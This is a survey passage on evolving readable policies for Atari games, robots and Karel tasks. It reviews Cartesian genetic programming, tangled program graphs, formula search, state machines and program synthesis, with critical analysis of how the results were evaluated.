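Suppose a program averages 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 300, and scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 100 episodes will be around 1,750. If a program with that recorded score becomes the parent, a better offspring that averages 1,200 will match that score only about once in 30 tries, so the search will almost certainly discard it.

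Cofala, Elend and Kramer (2020), in *Tournament Selection Improves Cartesian Genetic Programming for Atari Games*, measured the size of this effect. They rebuilt the 2018 method and ran it ten times on each of four games, with the same functions, 40 nodes and 10,000 evaluations. They then had the best program from each run play 20 new episodes.

They also tried two changes to the algorithm. In the first, the parent plays again in every generation, and its fitness is the average of all its episodes so far. This adds one evaluation to every nine, and the total stayed at 10,000. The second change keeps the repeated evaluations and replaces the single parent with a population of 15, made up of three survivors and 12 new offspring. The algorithm chooses a parent for each offspring by picking four programs at random and taking the fittest. This method, called *tournament selection*, allows a program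 that isn't the best overall to have offspring.

| Game | 2018 paper | Rebuilt method, during evolution | Rebuilt method, new episodes | Repeated evaluation, new episodes | Tournaments, new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 9,412 | 6,555 | 2,172 | 2,560 | 3,312 |
| Boxing | 38.4 | 49.0 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,568 | 2,469 | 611 | 856 | 1,157 |
| Space Invaders | 1,001 | 987 | 595 | 642 | 650 |

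When Cofala and colleagues rebuilt the method, the programs' scores on new episodes were between a quarter and three-fifths of those recorded during evolution. For Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the scores in the 2018 paper nearly match the ones Cofala and colleagues recorded during evolution. The 2018 scores are therefore probably fitness values too, and so overestimate how well the programs would do on new episodes.

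This matters for at least one of the eight wins, Asteroids. The best neural agent in the 2018 comparison scored 5,093 in that game. The rebuilt method scored 2,172 on new episodes, and the version with tournaments scored 3,312. The original programs may have been somewhat better than the rebuilt ones, since their recorded scores were higher, but to beat the neural agent on new episodes they would have needed more than half of their recorded scores. Cofala and colleagues did not retest any of the other seven wins.

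The Boxing score also drops, from 38.4 to about 11. That is still above the human tester's 4.3, but the spread across the ten runs was ±17.3, so only some runs produced a good player.

Evaluating the parent repeatedly made the recorded scores much more accurate. In Space Invaders, the gap between the score during evolution and the score on new episodes fell from 392 points to 2. Tournaments produced significantly better players than the rebuilt method in Asteroids and Ms. Pac-Man, but made no significant difference in Space Invaders or Boxing. Cofala and colleagues concluded that games like these need a more elaborate algorithm than 1+λ. None of their changes directly addresses constant policies, because a program that always performs the same good action will keep its place after any number of evaluations.

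### Selecting for variety

To escape local optima, Wilson and colleagues proposed *novelty search*, which selects programs for behaving differently from earlier ones, instead of or as well as for their score. A Centipede player that leaves the corner would then stay in the population for a while because its behaviour is new, giving later mutations time to improve it. They also suggested counting only the rewards from certain frames or actions, so that selection could favour a skill that adds little to the total score.

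Researchers who evolve neural networks to play Atari games have found that novelty search can help the search escape local optima. Work on evolving varied CGP policies has mostly used robots and other control tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues describe how Giorgia Nadizar, Eric Medvet and Dennis Wilson used *quality-diversity* algorithms, which try to find the best program for each of many kinds of behaviour, to evolve CGP policies that differ in both behaviour and graph structure. *Enhancing Adaptability in Embodied Agents* (Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson, 2025) aims to make robots that cope with unexpected changes, since many fail when conditions change only slightly.

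For Atari, Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, divided the player into modules and evolved them together as a readable pipeline. Their players did about as well as neural agents when the game had no random frame skipping, and worse when it did. This makes the good results hard to interpret. One would expect this drop if the players relied on exact timing, which can work without random skipping, but a policy that reacts poorly to the screen could produce the same pattern.

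### Typed graphs and recent results

In 2024, Camilo De La Torre, Kévin Cortacero, Sylvain Cussat-Blanc and Dennis Wilson, from the Toulouse group that ran the 2018 experiment, published *Multimodal adaptive graph evolution*, a multi-type extension of CGP. In the 2018 programs, any function could take any input. The multi-type system treats images and numbers as separate types, so a function that needs an image can receive one. This makes it practical to include more specialised image operations.

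De La Torre and colleagues then used this system for Atari in *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* (2025). They limited the programs' size and built them from simple operations whose effects people already understand. They evolved players for three games and reported that these programs, which a person can follow in full, played competitively.

In the most recent work in this line, Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026) test each program under several representative conditions during evolution. A policy that succeeds through one coincidence will fail in some of the other conditions, which lowers its fitness. The method is less effective against a constant policy, which can still win if its one action works well in every condition.

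Their results are for Pong, Bowling and Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The last column gives the averages from 2018, which are probably too high for the reasons above.

| Game | 2026 average | 2026 best | Human average | Best neural result | CGP in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.47 | 21 | 14.6 | 21 | 20 |
| Freeway | 26.09 | 28 | 29.6 | 34 | 28.2 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 | over 200 | 85.8 |

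Bowling improved the most, with its average score doubling since 2018 to slightly above the human average. Pong scores were already near the maximum. In Freeway, the 2026 programs remain below the human average, and even their best score is six points below the best neural result.

Berghegger and colleagues entered this work for the Humies, an annual award for evolutionary methods that match human performance, and it became a finalist in 2026. In their entry, they describe the results as comparable to both human players and the state of the art. In the abstract of their paper, they write more modestly that the policies "approach human-level performance", which fits the Freeway result better. The comparison with neural agents uses best scores for both, which depend partly on luck and on how many episodes the agent plays.

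Berghegger and colleagues also examined how the search moves, using *search trajectory networks*, diagrams in which each point represents programs the search has visited and each arrow represents a move from one point to the next. A point is an attractor if many runs reach it and stay there. They found strong attractors, which supports Wilson and colleagues' 2018 explanation of why evolution settles on simple strategies.

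## Teams of programs joined into decision graphs

A CGP player uses the same small set of nodes on every frame. A *tangled program graph* divides the work among many small programs, only some of which run on any one frame. Kelly and Heywood introduced the method in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (2017) and tested it on 20 Atari games.

### Programs that bid

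Each program has eight registers and at most 96 instructions, and takes numbers from the screen as input. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide, take a cosine, logarithm or exponential, and flip the sign of a register that is smaller than some other value. The number in its first register when it finishes is its *bid*.

Each program also has one action attached to it, and its calculation affects only when the agent uses that action. Programs belong to *teams*. On every frame, all the programs in a team compute their bids from the same screen, and the team takes the action of the program with the highest bid.

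If the programs could read `ball_y` and `paddle_y`, a team of three could play the Pong policy from earlier. One program would bid `paddle_y - ball_y` for RIGHT (up), another would bid `ball_y - paddle_y` for LEFT (down), and the third would always bid 0.5 for NOOP.

Only teams receive a fitness score. If every program in the population competed for every decision, one that always bid high would always win, and the others would never choose an action. Within a team, such a program harms only its own team, which scores badly, and selection then removes it.

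### Tracing a decision

A program's action can be a joystick move or a pointer to another team. If the highest bidder points to a team, the programs in that team bid on the same screen, and this continues until the winner has a joystick move. The decision always starts at the *root team*. Here is a graph of two teams with made-up bids for one frame:

| Team | Program | Bid | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
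| A (root) | 1 | 0.4 | FIRE |
| A (root) | 2 | 2.1 | go to team B |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | RIGHT |
| B | 4 | −0.6 | LEFT |

Program 2 wins in team A, so the decision passes to team B. Program 3 wins there, and the agent moves right. Each team compares only its own bids, so it doesn't matter that 1.7 is less than 2.1.

Larger graphs can contain loops. Suppose team B also has a program 5, which bids 2.5 and points to a team C. In team C, one program bids 3.0 and points back to B, and another bids 0.9 for DOWN. The decision would go from A to B to C and then circle between B and C forever, because the screen and therefore the bids stay the same. To prevent this, a decision may not visit any team twice. At team C, it skips the bid of 3.0 and takes the next highest, so the agent moves down. Every team keeps at least one program with a joystick move, so every decision ends.

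In *A Comparison of Traversal Strategies for Tangled Program Graphs*, Ianta (2021) tried a looser rule that lets a decision return to a team but not follow the same program twice. In the example, the decision would return to B, skip program 5 and choose RIGHT. Across 20 Atari games, the two rules led to statistically very similar behaviour, though the agents reached their scores with different mixes of actions.

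### How the graphs grow

Evolution starts with 360 separate teams of two to five programs, and every program's action is a joystick move. In each generation, the algorithm deletes the worse-scoring half of the root teams and replaces them with mutated copies of randomly chosen survivors. Mutation can add or remove programs, or change their instructions or actions. A changed action is equally likely to be a joystick move or a pointer to another team, and these pointers join teams into graphs.

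A root team is any team that no program points to. The algorithm tests, copies and deletes only root teams. Once a program in another team points to a root team, the root team becomes an internal part of the other team's graph, and the algorithm leaves it unchanged while any program points to it. If the last pointer disappears, the team becomes a root again and has to compete with the other root teams.

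Pointers to other teams offer one way out of the local optima that trapped the CGP programs. If a Centipede player stays in the corner but another team in the population can already dodge, a single pointer can add that whole team to the player's graph, and the old policy can still handle the other situations.

The algorithm also enforces some variety by storing the 50 most recent frames that the agents have seen and requiring each new program's bids on them to differ from those of every other program. CGP, in contrast, keeps mutations that change nothing. But different bids don't guarantee different play. Adding 0.01 to all of a program's bids passes the test but rarely changes which program wins the bidding.

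Kelly and Heywood tested whether the graphs grow simply because mutation keeps adding to them, as expression trees tend to. The graphs did not develop in a control experiment that gave policies random fitness values, so the growth in the normal runs came from selection for higher scores.

### The first 20 Atari games

The programs read 1,344 numbers computed from the screen's 33,600 pixels. Kelly and Heywood divided the picture into 42 by 32 tiles, sampled half the pixels in each and reduced the colours to eight. They then recorded which of the eight colours appear in each tile as a number from 0 to 255. If the first colour counts as 1 and the third as 4, a tile containing both has the value 5, so a higher number doesn't mean a brighter tile. This reduction builds in the designers' assumption that most game objects are larger than one pixel.

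They ran evolution five times per game, for up to two weeks per run, with sticky actions and the same settings for all games. Each policy played five episodes in a generation and up to ten in its lifetime. The best policy from each run then played 30 new episodes, so these scores avoid the main weakness of the 2018 CGP scores, which were probably recorded during evolution.

The graphs scored higher than DQN on 15 of the 20 games and also beat the human reference on 7 of those. Some leads were small compared with the variation in scores, as in Alien. The table gives a selection, with the share of the 1,344 inputs that each graph reads and the average number of instructions it runs per decision.

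| Game | Program graph | DQN | Human | Teams | Inputs read | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 47,233 | 26,300 | 37,800 | 4 | 11% | 123 |
| Centipede | 34,732 | 8,309 | 11,963 | 28 | 39% | 516 |
| Frostbite | 8,144 | 328 | 4,335 | 21 | 28% | 382 |
| Double Dunk | 2 | −18.1 | −15.5 | 4 | 6% | 116 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,156 | 2,311 | 15,693 | 111 | 83% | 1,036 |
| Alien | 3,383 | 3,069 | 6,875 | 46 | 56% | 455 |
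| River Raid | 3,885 | 8,316 | 13,513 | 67 | 64% | 660 |
| Seaquest | 1,368 | 5,286 | 20,182 | 22 | 37% | 392 |

The graphs' sizes fit the games fairly well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find small pills all over a maze, and the graph reads most of the screen. Battle Zone is a tank game with large targets, so a few coarse readings are enough. The Battle Zone graph beat the human reference without making good use of the radar display at the top of the screen.

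The choice of games strongly favoured the graphs. Kelly (2018), in *Scaling Genetic Programming to Challenging Reinforcement Tasks Through Emergent Modularity*, explains that these were the games on which DQN scored less than 75 per cent of the human reference. DQN therefore fell short of the human on all 20 because of how the games were selected, and the 15 wins are weak evidence about Atari games in general.

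Suppose two methods each beat the human on half of all games, and their successes are unrelated. On the games where the first method loses to the human, the second still wins about half the time, so it looks much better even though the two are equally good. The effect is smaller in practice because some games are hard for every method. But the published DQN scores came from one training run per game, so the 20 games probably include some where that run was unlucky.

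Kelly and Heywood (2018), in *Emergent Solutions to High-Dimensional Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, removed this bias by testing all 49 games from the original DQN study. They found the graphs statistically equivalent to DQN and several improved versions of it. The graphs had a harder task than DQN in one respect, because DQN's published scores came from games without sticky actions.

### Simple policies again

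Some of the evolved graphs rely on the same kind of trick as the CGP programs. In a later experiment on Centipede, Kelly and Heywood (*Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs*, 2017) found a first-generation policy that chose up-right-fire on every frame and scored 12,890 points, more than DQN or the human reference. Ianta describes an Asteroids champion that holds left and fires as often as possible. The Double Dunk player scored exactly 2 in its test games while reading 6 per cent of the inputs, which also suggests a fixed trick.

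The Centipede score provides the constant-action baseline that Wilson and colleagues left out of their comparison. The first study's Centipede champion scored 2.7 times that baseline, so constant firing can't explain most of its score. Kelly and Heywood report that the Centipede players kept shooting from the far right but learned to avoid threats.

Other policies clearly depend on the screen. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving blocks of ice. The best policy did this for about 1,000 frames, then took about 200 more to walk to the entrance and go in. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best policy went straight for a power pill, which makes the ghosts edible for a while, and then ate ghosts in the same part of the maze.

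### One graph for three games

In the same experiment, Kelly and Heywood evolved single graphs that each play three games, either Centipede, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man or Asteroids, Battle Zone and Zaxxon. The algorithm picked one game at random every ten generations, and fitness depended only on that game. A policy that was good at one game could therefore die out when the game changed, so the algorithm protected the best policy for each game from deletion. The agents received only the screen, with no label for the current game.

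| Game | Best graph for this game | One graph for all three | DQN, trained on this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 30,689 | 14,683 | 8,309 |
| Frostbite | 3,836 | 3,092 | 328 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,127 | 3,988 | 2,311 |
| Asteroids | 2,389 | 1,431 | 1,629 |
| Battle Zone | 40,933 | 23,700 | 26,300 |
| Zaxxon | 4,484 | 4,364 | 4,977 |

The first group's shared graph beat DQN on all three games. The second group's graph scored slightly lower than DQN on all three, but the differences were not statistically significant. DQN's task was easier because it used a separate network for each game. However, Kelly and Heywood chose games on which their method had already matched or beaten DQN. They also tested every saved policy and reported the best test scores, so those scores partly reflect luck.

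Sharing a graph lowered the score only slightly in Ms. Pac-Man but halved it in Centipede. The shared graph scored 14,683 points in Centipede, only 14 per cent more than the policy that never changes its action, so it may not have learned much about the game.

Switching between games during evolution was essential, because graphs evolved on one game scored close to nothing on most of the others. The Centipede champion scored 0 in Frostbite and 60 in Ms. Pac-Man. In the shared graph that Kelly and Heywood examined, the root team took part in every decision, seven teams contributed to both Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and the rest specialised in a single game. Kelly later evolved single graphs that could play up to five games.

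The single-game champions' test results also cast some doubt on the exact scores. Kelly and Heywood took these champions from their first study, but the Frostbite score fell from 8,144 to 5,358, and the Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 5,156 to 7,920. They don't explain the changes, which are large for averages over 30 episodes.

### Size and computing cost

A graph can contain many teams but still need little computation per decision, because only the teams along one path run. The shared graphs ran three to six teams per decision on average. In the 49-game study, Kelly and Heywood counted between 71 and 2,346 instructions per decision, depending on the game. For DQN, they estimated about 1.6 million weights in the final layers plus 3.2 million operations in the layers that process the image.

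In speed tests, the graphs made between 758 and 2,853 decisions a second on an ordinary 2.2 GHz processor. DQN made 5 on a 3.2 GHz processor and 330 with a graphics card. The few million operations DQN needs for each decision should take such a processor only milliseconds, so slow software probably accounts for part of the gap. But DQN also needs at least 2,000 times as many operations as the graphs, and that difference doesn't depend on software.

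Training takes much more computation. In one of Ianta's Bowling runs, the population reached 3,250 teams and 50,184 programs. Desnos, Sourbier and colleagues (2021) found in *GEGELATI* that playing the games took up 99.8 per cent of the training time on Atari, so the way to speed up evolution is to play many games at once.

The open-source C++ library Gegelati trains policies in parallel by giving each processor core its own copy of the game. It also assigns a separate random seed to each policy test, so a run with the same starting seed gives the same result on any number of cores, provided the game is repeatable. Training was 18.9 times as fast on 24 cores as on one. On a single core, Gegelati was about 4 per cent slower than Kelly's original code.

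Gegelati also lets users change the instructions available to the programs, which can greatly affect scores. Desnos and colleagues evolved Frostbite players five times with the original eight instructions and five times without cosine, logarithm and exponential. After 400 generations, the champions averaged 8,042 points with the full set and 4,626 with the smaller one, and every champion with the full set outscored all those with the smaller one.

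### Flicker and memory

The 2017 graphs choose each action from a single frame, while DQN receives the last four. A single frame doesn't show which way objects are moving, and it may leave some objects out. Objects in Atari games often flicker because the console could not display many at once, so games drew them only on some frames. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a task *partially observable*, meaning that the observation leaves out part of the state that matters.

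One solution is a memory that lasts from frame to frame. If a program stores an enemy's position, the agent can still act on it when the enemy flickers out of view. Memory can also help the agent tell which way something is moving, as loops can in CGP. In 2020, Kelly and Wolfgang Banzhaf worked on temporal memory shared between programs that read the screen, and added instructions for two-dimensional images. *Evolving hierarchical memory-prediction machines in multi-task reinforcement learning* (Kelly, Voegerl and colleagues, 2021) combined temporal memory with agents that learn several tasks. Memory can also help such agents tell which task they are facing from how things move over time.

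### From joysticks to motors

In *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs*, Szolc, Desnos and Kryjak (2024) evolved program graphs to fly a simulated drone through a forest using only distance readings from a laser scanner, and compared them with neural policies trained by PPO. The drone could fly at ten speeds in each of four directions, for a total of 40 actions.

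With 50 fixed trees, the graph reached the goal in 90 per cent of flights and PPO in 93 per cent. With 100 trees, the graph did better than PPO, at 92 per cent against 83. When half the forest had moving trees, the graph reached the goal in only 65 per cent of flights against PPO's 83, even after Szolc and colleagues had tried twelve settings for the evolution and kept the best. They saw no obvious reason for the difference. A graph evolved among 50 trees reached the goal in only 53 per cent of flights among 100, against PPO's 72. It tended to dodge to one side, and with more trees to avoid, it drifted out of the permitted area.

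Many robots need several continuous actions at once, such as a turning force for each joint. *MAPLE* (Vacher, 2025) uses a separate register program for each action and sends each program's output directly to the robot. On simulated robots, this outperformed other genetic programming methods and a small neural policy, but it matched a larger network only on the simpler robots.

In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) place these groups of programs at the ends of a program graph. The teams bid as before, but the winning path now leads to a group of programs that controls all the joints. Earlier tests on standard robot tasks had shown no benefit over a single group. Vacher and colleagues suspected that those tasks don't require distinct behaviours, so they built a task that does. In it, a simulated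 two-legged runner with six joints has to climb a wall, crawl through a low tunnel, get through a maze, jump and climb stairs with gaps.

They also switched to *lexicase selection* for choosing parents. It puts the obstacles in a random order, keeps only the agents that score close to the best on the first, then filters those by the next, and so on. An agent that is excellent at jumping but poor at everything else can survive if jumping comes first, while selection by average score would probably discard it.

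Over ten runs of each method, graphs evolved with lexicase selection did significantly better on the full course than both graphs evolved with ordinary tournaments and single groups evolved with either kind of selection. The best graph mastered only part of the course. For each obstacle, a score of 1 is the average for agents evolved on that obstacle alone. The graph scored 0.95 in the tunnel, 0.77 on the stairs, 0.74 at the wall, 0.32 in the maze and 0.16 at the jump. It used the same group of programs for the jump and the stairs, which may explain the poor jumping. Unlike the Atari graphs, it received a number identifying the current obstacle, and its choice of group depended largely on that number.

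For comparison, Vacher and colleagues trained neural policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions. In five runs per obstacle, SAC always learned the tunnel quickly, usually needed more than a million steps for the maze and the stairs, learned the jump once and never learned the wall. When it trained on all five together, it solved two. The graph's results look better, but SAC is not designed for learning several tasks at once. They also made sure that their own single-group method could learn every obstacle but did not require the same of SAC, so the choice of tasks again favours the evolved programs.

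## Programs in hand-designed languages

A CGP program or a program graph can combine its functions in almost any way, and most of the combinations are useless as policies. Another approach is to design a small programming language for the task and search only programs written in it. The simplest of these domain-specific languages (DSLs) contain only formulas, and others add tests, memory or loops. A richer language can express better policies, but there are more programs to search.

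### Grammars and small edits

A *grammar* is a set of rules for replacing symbols, and it defines which programs belong to a DSL. This small one covers the three-line Pong policy:

```
E ::= A | if B then A else E
B ::= ball_y < paddle_y | ball_y > paddle_y
A ::= RIGHT | LEFT | NOOP
```

The vertical bar means "or". A program starts as the symbol E, and the computer replaces each E, B or A with one of its options until none is left. Every program built this way will run.

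With at most two tests, this grammar allows 129 programs, so a computer can try them all. With at most ten tests, it allows about 218 million, and useful languages have far more than two conditions.

For larger languages, a common method is *local search*, which makes small edits to a program and keeps those that raise its score. But small edits often have large effects or none. Of the eight ways to change one symbol of the Pong policy, six stop the paddle from following the ball in at least one direction, and the other two change only what happens when the heights are equal. In the policy's neural version, changing a weight by 0.01 shifts the paddle's stopping point by a pixel or two, so a search can improve the policy gradually.

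Game scores often make the search for a good program even harder, because early programs may all score zero. Many of the methods below therefore guide the search with something in addition to the score.

### Formulas

A typical grammar for formulas has one symbol:

```
F ::= sensor | constant | F + F | F − F | F × F | F / F | sin F
```

The result can be the action itself, such as a steering force, or its sign can decide between two actions. CartPole is a standard test in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found this policy for it, which is a single formula and a comparison:

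```
if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0: LEFT
else: RIGHT
```

The cart's position and velocity are x and v, and the pole's angle and angular velocity are θ and ω. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and the other readings are zero, the formula gives −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the cart moves right, back under the pole. The policy scores 500, the maximum.

Genetic programming can find formulas like this without playing the real game. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) learned a model of a system from existing recordings of its states and actions, then evolved formulas that performed well in the model. For comparison, they also evolved formulas to imitate the actions of a good policy that people couldn't read, using *symbolic regression*, which evolves a formula to fit data. Evolving against the model worked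 better on all three of their tasks, which were cart-pole balancing, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and controlling a simulated industrial system. Imitation likely did worse because it treats all errors alike, so a formula can match the good policy almost everywhere and still fail when the pole is about to fall.

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a method in which a neural network generates formulas for controlling a system, one symbol at a time. Training makes the network more likely to produce formulas like the high-scoring ones. The training is *risk-seeking*, meaning it is aimed at improving the network's best formulas even if the average one gets worse, because only the best formula matters in the end. On eight benchmark tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average normalised score than seven deep reinforcement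 learning algorithms.

Formulas become much harder to find as the number of simultaneous actions grows. A walking robot needs one for each joint, and a good formula for the knee gets no reward if the hip formula makes the robot fall over. With a million candidates for each of six joints, there are 10³⁶ combinations. The 2021 method therefore starts from a trained neural policy. It searches for a formula for one joint while the network controls the others, keeps that formula, and moves on to the next joint. This reduces the problem to six searches over a million candidates each, but it requires a working neural policy. Vacher's evolved controllers had similar trouble with the more complex robots.

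Formulas also need inputs that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel rarely is. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore builds its formulas from objects in the picture.

### Switching between controllers

One formula has to work in every situation. A more expressive language lets the program test its situation and switch between formulas. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, designed such a language for driving a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator:

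```
E ::= C | if B then E else E
C ::= c1 × P + c2 × I + c3 × D
B ::= c0 + c1 × sensor1 + ... + ck × sensork > 0 | B or B | B and B
```

C is a *PID controller*, a standard engineering formula for holding a quantity at a target. P is the current gap between the target and the sensor's reading, I is the sum of recent gaps (here the last five), and D is the latest change in the gap. The designers supply this structure, and the search finds the constants and the conditions for switching.

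The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues found uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Written without repetition, it is:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001: target = 0.44
else:                         target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × P + 0.01 × I + 48.79 × D     # P, I and D use RPM
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track, and RPM is its engine speed. With the engine speed steady at 0.41, the gap between the target and current engine speed is 0.03 in the middle of the track, so the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.15, or about 0.12. Away from the middle, the target is below the current engine speed and the result is about −0.04, so the car stops accelerating. The program therefore drives faster when the car is well centred.

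The search method, *neurally directed program search* (NDPS), uses a neural driver as a teacher:

1. Train a neural driver with deep reinforcement learning and record it driving a lap.
2. List short program templates with blanks for the constants. Fill the blanks so that each program's actions match the neural driver's as closely as possible, and start from the program that earns the most reward.
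3. Drive with the current program and add some of the situations it gets into to the recorded ones, along with what the neural driver would do there.
4. Generate similar templates, fill in their constants, and move to the program that best matches the neural driver in all the recorded situations.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

The distance between a program *e* and the neural driver *N* is the total difference between their actions over the set *H* of recorded situations:

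$$d(N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - N(h) \rVert$$

This distance is a better guide than the reward for a whole lap because it falls slightly when an edit makes a program steer slightly better, even if the car still crashes at the same corner. Step 3 matters because a good neural driver never heads for a wall, so its own laps contain no examples of how to steer away from one. Verma and colleagues report that they needed the neural teacher to find a program that could complete a lap.

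The programs were slower than the neural drivers that served as their teachers. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) lists the lap times from the 2018 experiment. On the two training tracks, the programs took 61 and 158 seconds, and the neural drivers took 54 and 109. But the programs finished laps on unfamiliar tracks where the neural drivers crashed, perhaps partly because the programs drove more slowly.

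Imitation can also fail because the neural driver can combine all 29 sensors in ways that no short program can copy, so the closest available program may drive badly. Researchers call this mismatch the *representation gap*. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced PROPEL, which reduces the gap by changing the policy that the program imitates. PROPEL improves a policy with neural training while keeping it close to what a program can express, then finds a program that imitates it and starts the next round from that program. The paper proves results about when this process converges, and reports much better policies than earlier methods for learning programs produced.

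### State machines

The driving programs choose each action from recent sensor readings and keep no record of what stage of a task they are in. A *state machine* keeps such a record. It is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and changes mode when a condition becomes true.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, searched for policies of this type. One of their tasks is to drive out of a parking space between two other cars. The action in each mode is constant, and the conditions for changing mode follow this grammar, where s[i] is a sensor reading and v is a constant:

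```
B ::= s[i] ≥ v | s[i] ≤ v | B and B | B or B
```

Rajabpour and colleagues describe a policy of this kind with three modes. In the first, the car moves forward while steering left. When the car is 0.30 or less from the one in front, the policy switches to the second mode, in which the car reverses while steering right. The policy alternates between these two modes until the car is clear of the one in front, then switches to the third, which straightens the car.

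A tight space may need ten of these manoeuvres and a wide one only two, but the same policy handles both because it can repeat the loop any number of times. Inala and colleagues call this *inductive generalisation*. A fixed list of actions would work only for spaces that need the same number of manoeuvres.

Their search method, *adaptive teaching*, also uses a teacher that adjusts to its student. The teacher looks for a sequence of actions that earns a high reward and stays close to what the current state machine does. The student then groups similar stretches of the sequence into modes and searches for conditions that explain the changes between them. The cycle repeats with the new state machine.

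State machines become unwieldy as they grow, because every mode may need a condition for moving to every other mode. The number of possible transitions rises from 12 with four modes to 380 with twenty. Putting more behaviour into each mode can reduce the number of modes needed. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) does this by making each mode a readable program instead of a constant action.

### Loops and tests in Karel

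Ordinary programming languages express repetition with loops. Much of the research on policies with loops uses Karel, a simple language originally designed for teaching programming, in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Without its bracket symbols, the grammar is:

```
S ::= while B: S | if B: S | if B: S else: S | repeat n: S | S; S | action
B ::= h | not h
h ::= frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
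      | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
action ::= move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
```

The robot can check only for walls next to it and for markers in its own square. In a task called Seeder, it has to put one marker in every square of an empty eight-by-eight grid. This program earns the full score:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    putMarker
    move
    move
    while markersPresent:
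        turnRight
        move
```

After placing a marker, the robot moves two squares ahead. If that square already has a marker, the robot keeps turning right and moving until it finds an empty one. The program is short, but it would be hard to reach by single edits. For example, changing the first condition to `markersPresent` would prevent the outer loop from starting, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.

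Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tried to make such programs easier to find by turning each one into a *vector*, a list of numbers that a search can change gradually. Their method, LEAPS, has two stages. In the first, a pair of neural networks learns to translate programs into vectors and back, using 35,000 randomly generated programs. Training rewards the networks for three things:

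- The program that comes out should have the same text as the one that went in.
- It should take the same actions when it runs. `repeat 2: move` and `move; move` have different texts but do the same thing, so their vectors should be close together.
- Another network should be able to predict the program's actions from its vector.

In the second stage, LEAPS samples a group of vectors, turns them into programs and scores each program on the task. It then samples the next group from around the vectors whose programs scored best. This search is called the *cross-entropy method*. The first stage doesn't depend on the task, so the same vectors can be used for many tasks.

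Trivedi and colleagues tested LEAPS on six tasks. On three, its programs scored higher than neural policies that received the whole grid, and on two, both had perfect scores. LEAPS did worse only on Harvester, where the robot has to collect a marker from every square. It scored 0.45 there, compared with 0.90 for the neural policy. Trivedi and colleagues' handwritten solution to Harvester was longer and more complex than most of the training programs.

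Trivedi and colleagues also trained a network to write programs directly from reward, without the first stage of LEAPS. It scored lower than LEAPS on every task. In a separate experiment, where it had to reproduce the behaviour of a given program, it rarely wrote loops or conditionals and produced long lists of actions instead. They think this is because adding one correct action brings reward immediately, while a loop brings none until it is complete.

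LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278 different programs per task when Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) ran it on the same six tasks in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write Karel programs. It got broadly similar scores after trying only 28 to 63 per task, not counting the 50,000 programs they trained it on.

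### Searching programs or vectors

Researchers learn vectors because they expect these to be easier to search than the programs themselves. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) tested this in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* and found that the programs were easier to search.

Their alternative was *hill climbing* on the programs. The search starts with a random program and makes 250 mutated copies. Each mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a new part generated from the grammar. If a copy scores higher than the current program, the search continues from that copy. Otherwise, it restarts from a new random program. Each run could test up to a million programs, scoring each from 16 starting positions.

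Carvalho and colleagues compared hill climbing with three methods that search vectors: LEAPS; HPRL, which extends LEAPS by combining several programs into a longer one; and CEBS, their own improved search, which keeps a group of the best vectors and explores around each. On LEAPS's original six tasks, hill climbing, HPRL and CEBS all achieved perfect scores. The table shows the average scores on four harder tasks.

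| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | CEBS | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The scores for LEAPS and HPRL come from earlier papers, so the comparison with CEBS is the fairest. CEBS found the program for Seeder shown above, and its perfect score on Seeder shows that part of LEAPS's problem was its search algorithm. But hill climbing still did much better than CEBS in DoorKey and Snake.

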